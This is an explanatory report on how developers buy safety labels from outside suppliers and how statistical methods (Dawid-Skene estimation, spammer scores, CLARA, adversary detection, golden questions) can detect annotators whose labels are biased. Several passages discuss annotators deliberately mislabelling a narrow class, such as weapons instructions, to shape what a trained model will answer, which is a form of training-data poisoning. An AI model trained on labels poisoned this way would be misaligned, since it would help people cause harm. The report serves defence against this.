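# Detecting biased safety labels from contracted annotators

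## How safety labels are bought and what counts as a biased one

A safety label is a judgement that an AI model's output is safe or unsafe, or that one of two outputs is less harmful than the other. Developers train models on these labels, so a chatbot learns what to refuse partly from examples that people have already judged. Large developers buy much of this labelling from outside companies. The developer sets a policy, and the outside company finds people to apply it and returns their labels. The developer has often never met these people. If one of them departs from the policy in a consistent direction, the model can learn that bias.

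An annotator, also called a rater, labeller or tasker, is a person paid to label content or model outputs. A supplier is a company that recruits, pays and supervises annotators for a developer.

### The companies between developer and annotator

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counted at least 30 suppliers working for five companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinationals, published her list in March 2026. Silva used only public documents, so the true number is probably higher. Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to name the annotation services they used. Amazon appeared to use 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

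Some suppliers, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, are outsourcing firms that typically employ or contract a workforce to serve a client. Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI instead run platforms where large pools of remote workers pick up work by the project or task. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on Fast Company, reports that Mercor's chief executive puts its network at more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists. It also reports that Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes work that passes through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

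Developers differ in how much of this they can see. A former Sama worker in Nairobi told Arends that she and her colleagues did everything on Meta's software, while Sama tracked only their time. A developer in Meta's position could know who gave each label and how long it took. A developer that receives a finished file may have only an account number beside each label, or less. This matters because most ways of finding a biased annotator begin by grouping labels by annotator.

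Annotators often know little about the buyer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Katya, a pseudonymous Mercor worker who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria for a company her managers called only "the client". In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a former rater also reports never learning whose model the work was shaping. Projects can also end abruptly. Katya's stopped two days after she joined, and in April 2026 Sama made more than 1,000 people in Nairobi redundant after Meta ended its engagement there. This turnover makes biased labels harder to detect, because an annotator who leaves after a few hundred labels has produced very little to test.

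### One label, from policy to model

Suppose an annotator has to label a chatbot's reply to a user who asked how people break into office buildings. The reply says, in general terms, that intruders avoid security and look for unsecured entrances.

The answer depends on the labelling policy, the written instructions for what counts as unsafe. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) described an 83-page example that anyone with the link could open. Under Surge's guidance, the reply above is acceptable, but the chatbot should refuse a user who asks "how do I break into an office building?" It may explain how factories make guns, but not how to make a 3D-printed one. Surge also warned annotators who kept marking things unsafe against their own instincts that they might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". The company told Inc. that the document was several years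 old and purely for internal research, although it was last updated in July 2024, a year before the article. An annotator working under rules like these has to reverse a label because of a word or two in the prompt.

Annotators' instructions do not always come from the developer. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, which relays Business Insider's reporting, describes a spreadsheet of approved and blacklisted websites for people working on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that it had not known the spreadsheet existed and that Surge had created it without Anthropic's involvement. Surge declined to comment on this. The spreadsheet dealt with sources, and nobody has alleged that it distorted safety labels. But a supplier could rewrite a safety policy without the developer's involvement, and all its annotators would then depart from the developer's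 policy together while following the instructions they were given.

Next the supplier chooses and trains people. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a careful process in which a data service company supplied a stable core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators. They studied the categories of harm, did trial work and passed a qualifying exam before they started, and audits in several stages followed. But in a survey of 160 US data workers, reported in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. A union helped to run the survey, and it covered data work of every kind, so the figure does not apply directly to safety labelling. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that exams and audits are the norm.

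The annotator then reads the exchange and decides. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, tells its human judges to go by the visible evidence and the policy text, set aside personal preference and any general safety rule, and add a brief note if the image is ambiguous. These instructions are a good example of what a buyer wants from annotators at this stage. But the terms of pay can give an annotator good reason to settle for whichever answer is quickest. A communications freelancer in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* saw her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she earned nothing for assignments that ran over the limit.

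A reviewer may check the label before it leaves the supplier, but much of the checking happens before the real work begins. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation by models, annotators label a pilot set independently, then go through their disagreements with an adjudicator to settle what each label covers. After that they work alone. Annotators for *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) went through three rounds of calibration until they agreed well enough to go on. This kind of calibration removes a good deal of honest confusion. It protects much less against an annotator who behaves well on the pilot set, or whose quirks concern a kind of item that the pilot set barely covers.

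Some research teams now use language models instead of people to label samples. *Omni-UBench* (2026) used four (Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral and Seed-1.6) to relabel existing samples under a written policy. Labels produced this way are not a neutral standard, because models also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that when five language models labelled exchanges from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, any two of them disagreed on roughly 10 to 20% of the exchanges.

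Finally, the developer trains a model on the labels. This may be a classifier, also called a guardrail, which screens prompts or replies and blocks the unsafe ones. Or it may be a reward model, which learns to score outputs from people's comparisons; the developer then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score well. An annotator who wrongly labels the office-building reply unsafe pushes the system slightly towards refusing harmless questions, while one who labels real break-in instructions safe pushes it slightly towards allowing harmful replies. Developers have only recently begun to treat human labelling as a source of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported Anthropic's concession that its first risk report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

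### What the annotator hands over

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work done by outside annotators. Safety evaluation produces the simplest label, safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm attached. Some projects use finer scales. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators who could not see one another's answers rated each prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The researchers then merged the four ratings into two for training, which discards information useful to a buyer looking for bias. An annotator who leans one way may do so mostly on borderline items, where choosing a rating just across the middle of the scale looks like ordinary doubt.

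Preference selection yields a preference label, a record of which of two outputs an annotator judged better or less harmful. Surge's annotators also explained their choices in writing, according to the investment research site Contrary Research, and Surge's specialists wrote rubrics, which are scoring sheets for grading a model's answers. A preference label is harder to check than a safe-or-unsafe label because the policy may allow both outputs or forbid both, and then it may not settle which one the annotator should have preferred. A skewed rubric can do more damage than a skewed label, since one rubric may be used to grade many outputs.

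Adversarial testing means trying to provoke a model into breaking its rules. It mainly produces a collection of attacks, so a tester's blind spot results in missing attacks rather than wrong labels.

### Error, bias and narrow bias

Random error is deviation from the labelling policy in no particular direction. A tired annotator marks some safe items unsafe and some unsafe items safe, and over many labels these errors partly cancel. Bias is deviation in a consistent direction, such as calling unsafe items safe. A narrow bias affects only one class of items, the target class, and the annotator labels everything else normally. For example, an annotator might label hate speech, self-harm and fraud as accurately as anyone else but mark instructions for making weapons as safe.

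These definitions take the policy as the standard, so an annotator whose judgement is wiser than the policy still counts as biased. A developer needs to know where its labels depart from its policy before it can decide whether the annotator has a point.

Most deviation probably has an innocent cause. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three such causes. They found examples by fitting a small, readable model to each person's labels in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the same 350 chatbot conversations.

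An annotator may have misunderstood the task. DICES raters were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was harmless. The remedy is clearer task instructions, better training and quality control. The safety policy doesn't need to change, because these raters were answering a different question from the one it covers.

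The policy may also be ambiguous. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts who supplied the reference labels had called such replies safe, but the policy could be read either way. In this case the developer should rewrite the policy, because retraining the raters would only teach them to guess what the experts had in mind.

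Annotators who understand both the task and the policy may still disagree because their values differ. One DICES conversation suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college education tended to call it unsafe, while those with less schooling tended to call it safe. Oesterling and colleagues claim no causal link between background and judgement. Neither more training nor a penalty would address this kind of disagreement, so they recommend deliberating about how to take differing perspectives into account. The usual majority vote skips that deliberation and silently drops the minority view. They acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values overlap, since clarifying a vague rule requires taking a side.

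Deliberate bias is a fourth source. An annotator may want the finished model to answer certain requests, or someone else may be paying for that result. Labels alone may not distinguish this annotator from an honest one. Someone who marks instructions for printing a gun as safe may have stretched a permission to discuss gun manufacture in general, may believe that such knowledge should be free, or may hope that the model will hand it out. All three could deliver the same labels. Correcting them helps a little, because someone who misread the rule should stop once it is explained, but a saboteur can also stop and start again later. Asking for reasons has limits too, because even honest people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. A buyer can therefore set suspect labels aside on statistical grounds, but it needs other evidence, such as account records or a pattern of payments,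 before accusing anyone.

### The basic measurements

Known-answer items are items whose correct labels the buyer already has. The buyer mixes them, unmarked, into the ordinary work and compares the annotator's answers with the correct labels. These items can expose a narrow bias only if some of them belong to the target class.

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same item the same label, often corrected for matches expected by chance. It is cheap because it requires no stored answers. However, it cannot show which annotators are right, and a group that shares a mistake will have high agreement.

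A confusion matrix is a table that gives, for each true label, the probability that the annotator assigns each possible label. With two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", it has four cells. The bias considered here shows up in the cell for the probability that the annotator labels an unsafe item safe.

The false-alarm rate of any test built on these measurements is the probability that it flags an annotator who is not biased, and its power is the probability that it flags one who is. Flagging people more readily raises both. False alarms can harm annotators. Dagens PS mentions a worker who described losing an account, and $3,000 in unpaid work, over accusations of cheating that the worker denies.

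### The example contract

We can compare detectors on equal terms by using a hypothetical contract with fixed numbers. A developer hires 200 annotators through a supplier. Each annotator labels 5,000 items as safe or unsafe. The items are divided into 50 classes of 100, and 30% of all items are unsafe. Ordinary annotators mislabel 5% of safe items and 5% of unsafe items. One biased annotator labels 45% of the items in a target class as safe, although every item in that class is unsafe. In the other classes, this annotator has the usual 5% error rate.

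| Expected errors | Ordinary annotator | Biased annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Target class (100 items) | 5 | 45 |
| Other 49 classes (4,900 items) | 245 | 245 |
| All 5,000 items | 250 | 290 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 94.2% |
| Unsafe items called safe (of 1,500) | 75 (5%) | 115 (7.7%) |

Overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. By chance, an ordinary annotator's error count varies with a standard deviation of about 15 (√(5,000 × 0.05 × 0.95)), so on average about one of the 199 ordinary annotators would make 290 or more errors without any bias. The buyer would also need the correct answers to all 5,000 items to count these errors, and would then have no reason to pay for labels.

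This one annotator would also do only modest damage if the developer pooled everyone's labels. The 200 annotators produce 20,000 labels in the target class, about 1,000 of which would be wrong anyway, and the bias adds 40 more errors. The bias would matter far more if the supplier sent that class to a handful of specialists, or if several annotators shared it. The number of altered labels needed to shift a trained model is an empirical question.

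Within the target class, however, an ordinary annotator makes about 5 errors in 100 items, give or take 2, and the biased one makes about 45. Anyone who checked those items against correct answers would see the difference at once, but the buyer does not know in advance which of the 50 classes to check, or whether any annotator is biased.

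## Telling biased annotators from careless ones in adult-content labelling

A buyer who lacks the correct answers can still pay several people to label the same item and compare their labels. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes using this method for a job close to safety labelling. Advertisers wanted to keep their ads off unsuitable web pages, so Ipeirotis needed people to rate sites as G (general audience), PG (parental guidance), R (restricted) or X (pornographic) to train a classifier. A student intern rated 200 sites an hour for $15, while workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated 2,500 an hour for $12. But one worker rated almost everything G, including 99.2% of the pornographic sites.

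Redundant labels make a worker like that fairly easy to detect, but it is harder to avoid also rejecting useful workers. In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) argued that existing techniques misjudged workers because they did not distinguish errors that a buyer can undo from those it can't.

### Errors that a buyer can undo

Ipeirotis's example of a useful but biased rater was the chief executive of AdSafe Media, a company that had helped with the project. The executive was very strict. This is the confusion matrix, with a row for each true rating:

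| True rating | Rated G | Rated PG | Rated R | Rated X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| PG | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| R | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| X | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose 85% of sites are G and 5% fall under each of the other three ratings. The executive gets 73% of the sites wrong, while a lazy worker who rates every site G without looking gets only 15% wrong. Anyone who ranked the two by error rate would fire the executive and keep the lazy worker.

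The executive's ratings still contain nearly all the information the buyer wants. This rater gives a PG only to G sites, so the buyer can change every PG back to G. Every X rating is correct. Only the R ratings remain in doubt, because half of those sites are really PG. When the lazy worker rates a site G, by contrast, the buyer is left with the same 85% guess it could have made before paying anyone.

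Ipeirotis turned this into a number. For each rating that a worker gives, the buyer uses the worker's confusion matrix and the overall mix of sites to calculate the probability of each true rating. He called the result a soft label. Its expected cost, if all mistakes cost 1, is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from the soft label would differ, or 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. A soft label of 99% G and 1% PG costs 0.0198, and one spread evenly over all four ratings costs 0.75. The buyer averages this cost over everything the worker rated and compares it with the cost for a worker whose ratings carry no information:

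quality score = 1 − (worker's expected cost ÷ uninformative worker's expected cost)

With the mix of sites above, a tenth of the executive's ratings are R, each with a penalty of 0.5, and the rest have no penalty, so the average penalty is 0.05. The lazy worker's average is 0.27. The executive therefore scores about 0.81 and the lazy worker 0. A buyer can also set higher penalties for some mistakes, such as rating a pornographic site G, and a buyer of safety labels would presumably do the same for unsafe items labelled safe.

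Correction works less well for safety labels because there are usually only two of them. The executive could move most sites up a step and still keep them distinguishable. Suppose, however, that 30% of items are unsafe, and a strict annotator catches all of them and also marks 20% of the safe items unsafe. This annotator's "safe" labels are always right, but about a third of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, and the labels don't show which ones. A consistent bias is therefore correctable only if the labels still separate the cases the buyer cares about.

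### Estimating the matrices without the answers

All of this requires the confusion matrix, which a buyer without correct answers cannot get by counting errors. *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives the standard solution. In its model, every item has a true label that nobody observes, and every annotator has a fixed confusion matrix. Dawid and Skene also assume that, once an item's true label is known, one annotator's mistake on it makes another's neither more nor less likely.

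If we knew the matrices, we could work out the true labels, and if we knew the true labels, we could work out the matrices. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess and alternates:

1. Guess each item's true label from the votes.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate how common each label is, along with each annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
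4. Go back to step 2 until the numbers settle.

For safe-or-unsafe labels, step 3 is easiest to calculate using odds. The calculation starts with the odds that an item is unsafe before seeing its labels. For each annotator, it multiplies the odds by the probability that they would give their label to an unsafe item, divided by the probability that they would give the same label to a safe item.

In this invented example, three annotators label eight chatbot replies. The last four columns give the estimated probability that each reply is unsafe.

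| Reply | A | B | C | Share of votes | Round 1 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 67% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | unsafe | 67% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | unsafe | safe | safe | 33% | 24% | 55% | 100% |
| 5 to 8 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The vote shares add up to 2.67 unsafe replies out of eight, so the starting odds that a reply is unsafe are 0.5. On these first guesses, A labels 100% of unsafe replies and 25% of safe ones as unsafe, while B and C each label 62.5% of unsafe replies and 6.25% of safe ones as unsafe. For reply 4, A's "unsafe" label multiplies the odds by 4 (100% ÷ 25%), and the "safe" labels from B and C each multiply them by 0.4 (37.5% ÷ 93.75%). The odds become 0.5 × 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32, or a 24% probability that the reply is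 unsafe, so at this stage the estimate still agrees with the majority's "safe" label.

Replies 2 and 3 then become almost certainly unsafe, which makes A look more reliable and B and C look prone to missing unsafe replies. By round 5, reply 4 is more likely unsafe than safe, and after many more rounds its probability of being unsafe approaches 100%, so the method overrules two of the three annotators. It also estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, in which A makes no errors, while B and C never flag a safe reply but miss half of the unsafe ones.

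The independence assumption produces this result. If reply 4 is safe, B and C each missed one of three unsafe replies, and never the same one. If it is unsafe, each missed two of four, and they missed one of the four together, as we would expect if each independently missed half. The second case fits the assumption better. But eight replies are far too few to justify such certainty, and perhaps A made a mistake on reply 4.

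The labels would also fit equally well if every reply that all three annotators marked safe were really unsafe, and the annotators were wrong most of the time. Starting the method from the vote steers it away from this interpretation, but that is reasonable only if annotators generally do better than chance.

### A score for annotators who are not looking

Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, proposed a simpler summary of the matrix. They define a spammer as someone whose labels do not depend on the true label, whether because the person doesn't understand the task or isn't reading, or because the "person" is a bot. For two labels the score is

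S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where sensitivity is the probability of calling an unsafe item unsafe and specificity is the probability of calling a safe item safe. A perfect annotator scores 1. Someone who calls 70% of everything unsafe has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and scores 0. With more than two labels, the score compares every pair of rows in the confusion matrix and adds up the squared differences, scaled so that a perfect annotator again scores 1. AdSafe's executive would get 0.75 on this measure.

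Unlike Ipeirotis's measure, Raykar and Yu's score doesn't change with the mix of items, but they acknowledge that it cannot give some mistakes more weight than others. They recompute each score on 100 random resamplings of the data and rank annotators by the lower end of the 95% interval, so people who have labelled very little rank low until there is enough evidence. In a follow-up, *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2012), they removed spammers while estimating the true labels, and matched or beat the accuracy of earlier methods with far fewer annotators.

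The squaring is a problem for a buyer worried about bias, because an annotator who reverses every label gets the same score as one who is always right. The scores match because a buyer who spots the reversal can undo it. Raykar and Yu simulated ten good annotators, ten spammers and ten malicious annotators who flipped labels. The spammers all ranked at the bottom, while the malicious annotators were mixed in with the good ones. That ranking suits someone deciding whose labels contain information, but a buyer looking for sabotage needs to read the matrix itself.

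### Rater reliability at Facebook

Facebook, now Meta, used a model of this family on its own content reviewers. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) combines reviewers' decisions and estimates how certain the result is. It estimates one confusion matrix per reviewer, the true label of each item and how common violations are overall (Facebook, 2020). It can also take in scores from machine-learning models, which it treats as extra, artificial reviewers.

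The system saves money by requesting another review only when confidence in the current decision is too low. In production, this cut the number of reviews by up to 20% compared with majority voting. That figure measures efficiency, not how many biased reviewers the system found. Fewer repeat reviews may even make biased reviewers harder to detect, because an item reviewed by only one person has no second label for comparison.

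Facebook also found that reviewers' mistakes often correlate with task difficulty, which breaks the assumption that their errors are independent. Suppose 30% of items are unsafe, and three annotators, each with a 5% error rate, all call an item safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that the item is really unsafe is about 1 in 16,000. If the same items fool all three, the second and third opinions add nothing, and the chance is about 1 in 45. A buyer who assumes independence would be far too confident in the labels on items that people find hard.

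The model also assumes that each annotator behaves the same way throughout. If someone labels honestly for a month and then starts to let weapons instructions through, the method returns the average of their matrices for the two periods.

### Annotators who work together

Annotators who coordinate their errors deliberately break the assumption that annotators err independently. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method for finding them without known answers. The method records how often each pair of annotators agrees, without correcting for chance, in a table with a row and a column for every annotator.

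The agreement rates between honest annotators follow a pattern in this table. How often two of them agree depends only on their confusion matrices and on how common each true label is. With K possible labels, each matrix has K² entries, so K² numbers are enough to describe an annotator. Multiplying two annotators' corresponding numbers and adding the products gives their expected rate of agreement. This greatly restricts the values that the 3,600 cells in a table for 60 annotators can take together. In linear algebra terms, the table has low rank if we ignore the diagonal, where each annotator is compared with themselves. Adversaries who give the same wrong answers agree with one another in ways that do not fit this pattern, so the method divides the annotators into two groups by whether they fit it.

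The table does not show which group is honest, so the buyer must either know one trustworthy annotator or assume that most annotators are honest. There must also be more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible labels, so safe-or-unsafe labels require at least five. Their errors must be independent, and they must do better than chance. The adversaries may coordinate in any way, provided they do not see the honest annotators' answers.

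Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on 5,000 simulated items with three possible labels and 60 annotators, each of whom labelled about a fifth of the items. In one set of tests, the adversaries agreed on wrong answers for some items and gave correct answers for the rest, and the method identified them almost perfectly. In a more realistic set, they made ordinary, independent mistakes on the items they hadn't agreed to corrupt. With 30% of annotators behaving like this, the method worked when they corrupted a large share of the items, but when the share was small it put everyone in one group and found no adversaries.

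The researchers also planted simulated adversaries in six real datasets. Their method usually produced more accurate final labels than competing methods, though on some datasets accuracy dipped when only 10% of annotators were adversaries. The simulated adversaries corrupted 50% or 90% of the items, far more than an annotator with a narrow bias would.

A lone adversary is even harder to find, because an adversary's rate of agreement with an honest annotator takes the same algebraic form as the rate between two honest annotators. Only agreement among adversaries breaks this pattern, and a lone adversary has no others to agree with. The method therefore treats a single annotator with a narrow bias as an honest annotator with a slightly worse matrix.

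### A mistake that everyone shares

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of truth. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) shows why a more sophisticated method of this kind can't solve the problem. The paper uses "prejudice" to mean a cue that annotators share but that carries no information about the true label. In its example, teaching assistants grade exams and the professor rewards them for agreeing. If each assistant expects the others to favour neat handwriting, each has a reason to favour it too, including those who know the subject.

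The proof compares two situations. In the first, all the annotators know the right answers and report them. In the second, they all label according to the same prejudice, which happens to produce the same pattern of labels as the truth did in the first. A method that uses only the labels must reach the same conclusion in both situations because the data are identical. It is therefore wrong in the second situation if it rates every annotator as reliable, and wrong in the first if it rates any of them as unreliable.

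A model that equates agreement with accuracy will fail when annotators agree on the wrong label, and Della Penna and Reid argue that the method itself can cause this. Once a buyer pays people for agreeing, even an annotator who knows the right answer may earn more by guessing what the others will say. The argument is purely theoretical, and they left it to future experiments to test whether real annotators behave this way. Even without such incentives, a supplier that gave all its annotators the same mistaken reading of a policy would lead honest annotators to agree on wrong labels, and the model would not detect the error.

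The buyer needs some information from outside the labels, and a small number of known answers is enough. The buyer can use them to identify a few annotators as truthful or prejudiced, then judge others by whether they agree with those few on shared items, and so on through the workforce. Knowing the prejudice also works. A buyer who suspects that annotators are passing anything framed as fiction could label some items by that rule and see whose labels match.

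### The example contract

To run these methods on the example contract, we have to decide how many people see each item. Suppose five annotators label every item, so that the contract's million labels cover 200,000 different items. If all five are ordinary annotators, their majority is wrong on only about 0.1% of items, which makes it a good substitute for the truth. The biased annotator would then look like this:

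| Measure | Ordinary annotator | Biased annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items called safe, all classes | 5% | 7.7% |
| Safe items called unsafe, all classes | 5% | 5% |
| Raykar and Yu's score | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with an ordinary annotator | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| Unsafe items called safe, target class | 5% | 45% |

The single confusion matrix averages a 45% miss rate on 100 unsafe items with a 5% miss rate on the other 1,400, giving an overall rate of 7.7%. Raykar and Yu's score falls to that of an unbiased annotator with a 6.3% error rate. Agreement drops by less than one percentage point, while chance alone moves each pair's agreement by about three points because any two annotators share only about 100 items.

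Whether the rise from 5% to 7.7% is detectable depends on how much ordinary annotators differ from one another. An ordinary annotator misses 75 of 1,500 unsafe items, give or take about 8, and the biased one misses 115. That would stand out if all the ordinary annotators had the same underlying miss rate of 5%. But if their underlying rates varied with a standard deviation of just 1.5 percentage points, nine or ten of the 199 ordinary annotators would look at least as bad. The buyer also wouldn't know that the extra misses came from one class, and might well send the annotator for general retraining.

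A system that relies on the single matrix would also overestimate this annotator's reliability. If 30% of items are unsafe, the matrix implies that about 97% of the items this person labels safe really are safe. In the target class, where every item is unsafe, a safe label is always wrong. A buyer who followed Facebook's rule and paid for second opinions only when confidence was low might never ask for one, unless a classifier's score lowered that confidence.

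Estimating a separate matrix for each class solves most of this. The buyer could flag anyone who disagrees with the majority on 20 or more of the 100 items in a class. An ordinary annotator with a 5% error rate would do so about once in 10 million classes, so a false alarm is very unlikely even across 10,000 combinations of annotator and class. The biased annotator, with about 45 errors, is almost certain to be flagged. Some classes are ambiguous, and honest people will disagree about them more than 5% of the time, so the buyer should review the items before drawing conclusions about a flagged annotator.

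Using a separate matrix for each class takes much more data than using a single matrix. A single matrix describes an annotator with two numbers, while 50 matrices use a hundred. An annotator sees only about 29 unsafe items in each class outside the target class, so the estimated miss rate is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. An annotator who leaves after 300 labels will have seen about six items per class. If the buyer flagged annotators for three errors out of six, it would catch a biased annotator only 56% of the time. Producing the contract's million labels would take about 3,300 such annotators, and the same rule would raise about 370 false alarms among them.

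The classes also have to match the bias. Suppose the annotator passes requests framed as fiction, and these requests are spread evenly over all 50 classes. The 40 extra errors then average less than one per class, which is too few for the separate matrices to show the bias.

Pooling evidence across items can reduce the data needed. Meta's *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian processes* describes Theodon, a model the company used in production. It lets each labeller's accuracy vary smoothly with a classifier's score for how likely the item is to break the rules, instead of estimating separate matrices. Evidence from one item therefore also informs the estimate for items with similar scores. On public datasets, Theodon improved predictions of the true label by 1 to 4% over competing methods. However, items on different topics, such as instructions for making weapons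 and instructions for fraud, may get similar scores, and the model would then again average away a bias that affects only one topic.

A buyer can also estimate an annotator's bias partly from the groups they belong to. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, studied Wikipedia comments, each checked for toxicity by about ten annotators. Native English speakers called 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. Their model starts from what is typical of an annotator's demographic groups and adjusts as that person's own labels come in. A buyer could do the same with training cohorts or supervisors, which it may know more about and which seem likelier to explain a shared misreading of the policy. This would give the buyer a better first estimate for someone with only a few labels, but it could also cast suspicion on an honest newcomer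 because of their group. It also doesn't avoid the problem of shared mistakes. To show that groups differed, Liu and colleagues had to measure each annotator's bias against the majority vote, which they treated as the truth.

Using the majority label in place of the true one is most dangerous when few people label a class. Suppose the supplier sends all 100 items in the target class to the same five specialists, and three of them call the same 45 items safe. The majority label is then wrong on those 45 items. Measured against it, the three biased specialists have almost no errors, while the other two appear to be wrong on about 45 items each. A detector with one matrix per class would therefore flag the two honest annotators.

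## An experiment with known-answer items in preference labelling

When three of five specialists pass the same harmful replies, known-answer items from that class can show that the other two are right.

Known-answer items are harder to write for preference labels, because two careful people may prefer different replies. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a true label often doesn't exist. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for known-answer items that would still work. They modelled how annotators respond to hidden tests, proposed a way of choosing the test items, and tried it on 90 people. They were concerned with lazy annotators, though, and a biased annotator may work hard.

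### An annotator who chooses how hard to work

Economists use principal-agent models to describe deals in which one party pays another for work it cannot watch. In this model, the company announces a contract, and the annotator then chooses how much effort to put in. The company sees only the answers to n test items.

Effort is a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, it is the probability that the annotator treats an item carefully. The annotator's choices follow the preferences of the wider population on those items and are random, with equal odds for each reply, on the rest. If 90% of people prefer reply A, an annotator with an effort of 0.6 chooses it with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%.

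The company pays a base wage and a pass-or-fail bonus. It estimates the annotator's effort as the level that would make their test answers most likely, and pays the bonus if that estimate reaches a set threshold. The annotator weighs the money against the effort, which becomes more burdensome per unit as it rises. The company weighs the value of better labels against the wage bill. If it could see effort directly, it could pay for the level it wanted. Because it sees only test answers, it does worse than that, and Liu and colleagues calculated how quickly the gap shrinks as n grows.

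The shortfall arises because a careful annotator can still miss the bonus through bad luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for that possibility. If annotators cared only about their average pay, one test item would be enough. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, built a different payment rule on known-answer items and considered that assumption perfectly reasonable, since people who do tens or hundreds of tasks a day soon see their hourly wage settle at its average. Liu and colleagues instead assume that annotators dislike risk, and cite psychological studies in support. Which assumption fits probably depends on the contract, because luck mostly evens out over a hundred small bonuses but not with one large bonus at the end.

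### Why more test items help so slowly

Suppose first that an annotator's effort is fixed somewhat above the level required for the bonus. As the company adds test items, its estimate of that effort gets closer to the true value, and the chance that the annotator misses the bonus through bad luck shrinks exponentially.

When the better test practically guarantees the bonus to anyone a comfortable margin above the bar, part of that margin is wasted effort, so a strategic annotator cuts it. The company can raise the bar to keep effort at the level it wants, but the annotator will still be only just above the bar.

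The proof starts with a simple case in which each test item gives a score that varies around the annotator's true quality with a standard deviation of 1. The gain from a little more effort is

bonus × √(n/2π) × e^(−n × margin²/2)

where the margin is the distance between the annotator's quality and the bar. The annotator adds effort until this gain equals the cost of adding more, which for large n leaves a margin of about √(log n ÷ n). The average score over n items has a standard error of 1/√n, so the margin is only √(log n) standard errors, and that number grows very slowly. The chance of falling x standard errors below the mean is roughly proportional to e^(−x²/2) ÷ x. Putting in √(log n) for x gives 1/√(n log n).

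The table shows the chance of missing the bonus if the bonus and the cost of effort make the margin exactly √(log n ÷ n). The fixed annotator has the same margin at 25 items and keeps it as the number of items grows.

| Test items | Strategic annotator's margin | Strategic annotator misses the bonus | Fixed annotator misses the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
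| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | less than 1 in a trillion |

Quadrupling the number of test items cuts the strategic annotator's risk by only a little more than half. Liu and colleagues proved that this rate holds for a broad family of probability models, and that no pass-or-fail bonus can do better in the worst case. The company's shortfall shrinks at the same rate.

The slow rate depends on annotators being able to reduce their effort by small amounts. A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), contrasts it with earlier work in which annotators choose from a few separate effort levels. The exponential rate holds there because annotators can't reduce their effort only slightly. Real annotators can presumably read a little less carefully, so the slow rate seems more realistic.

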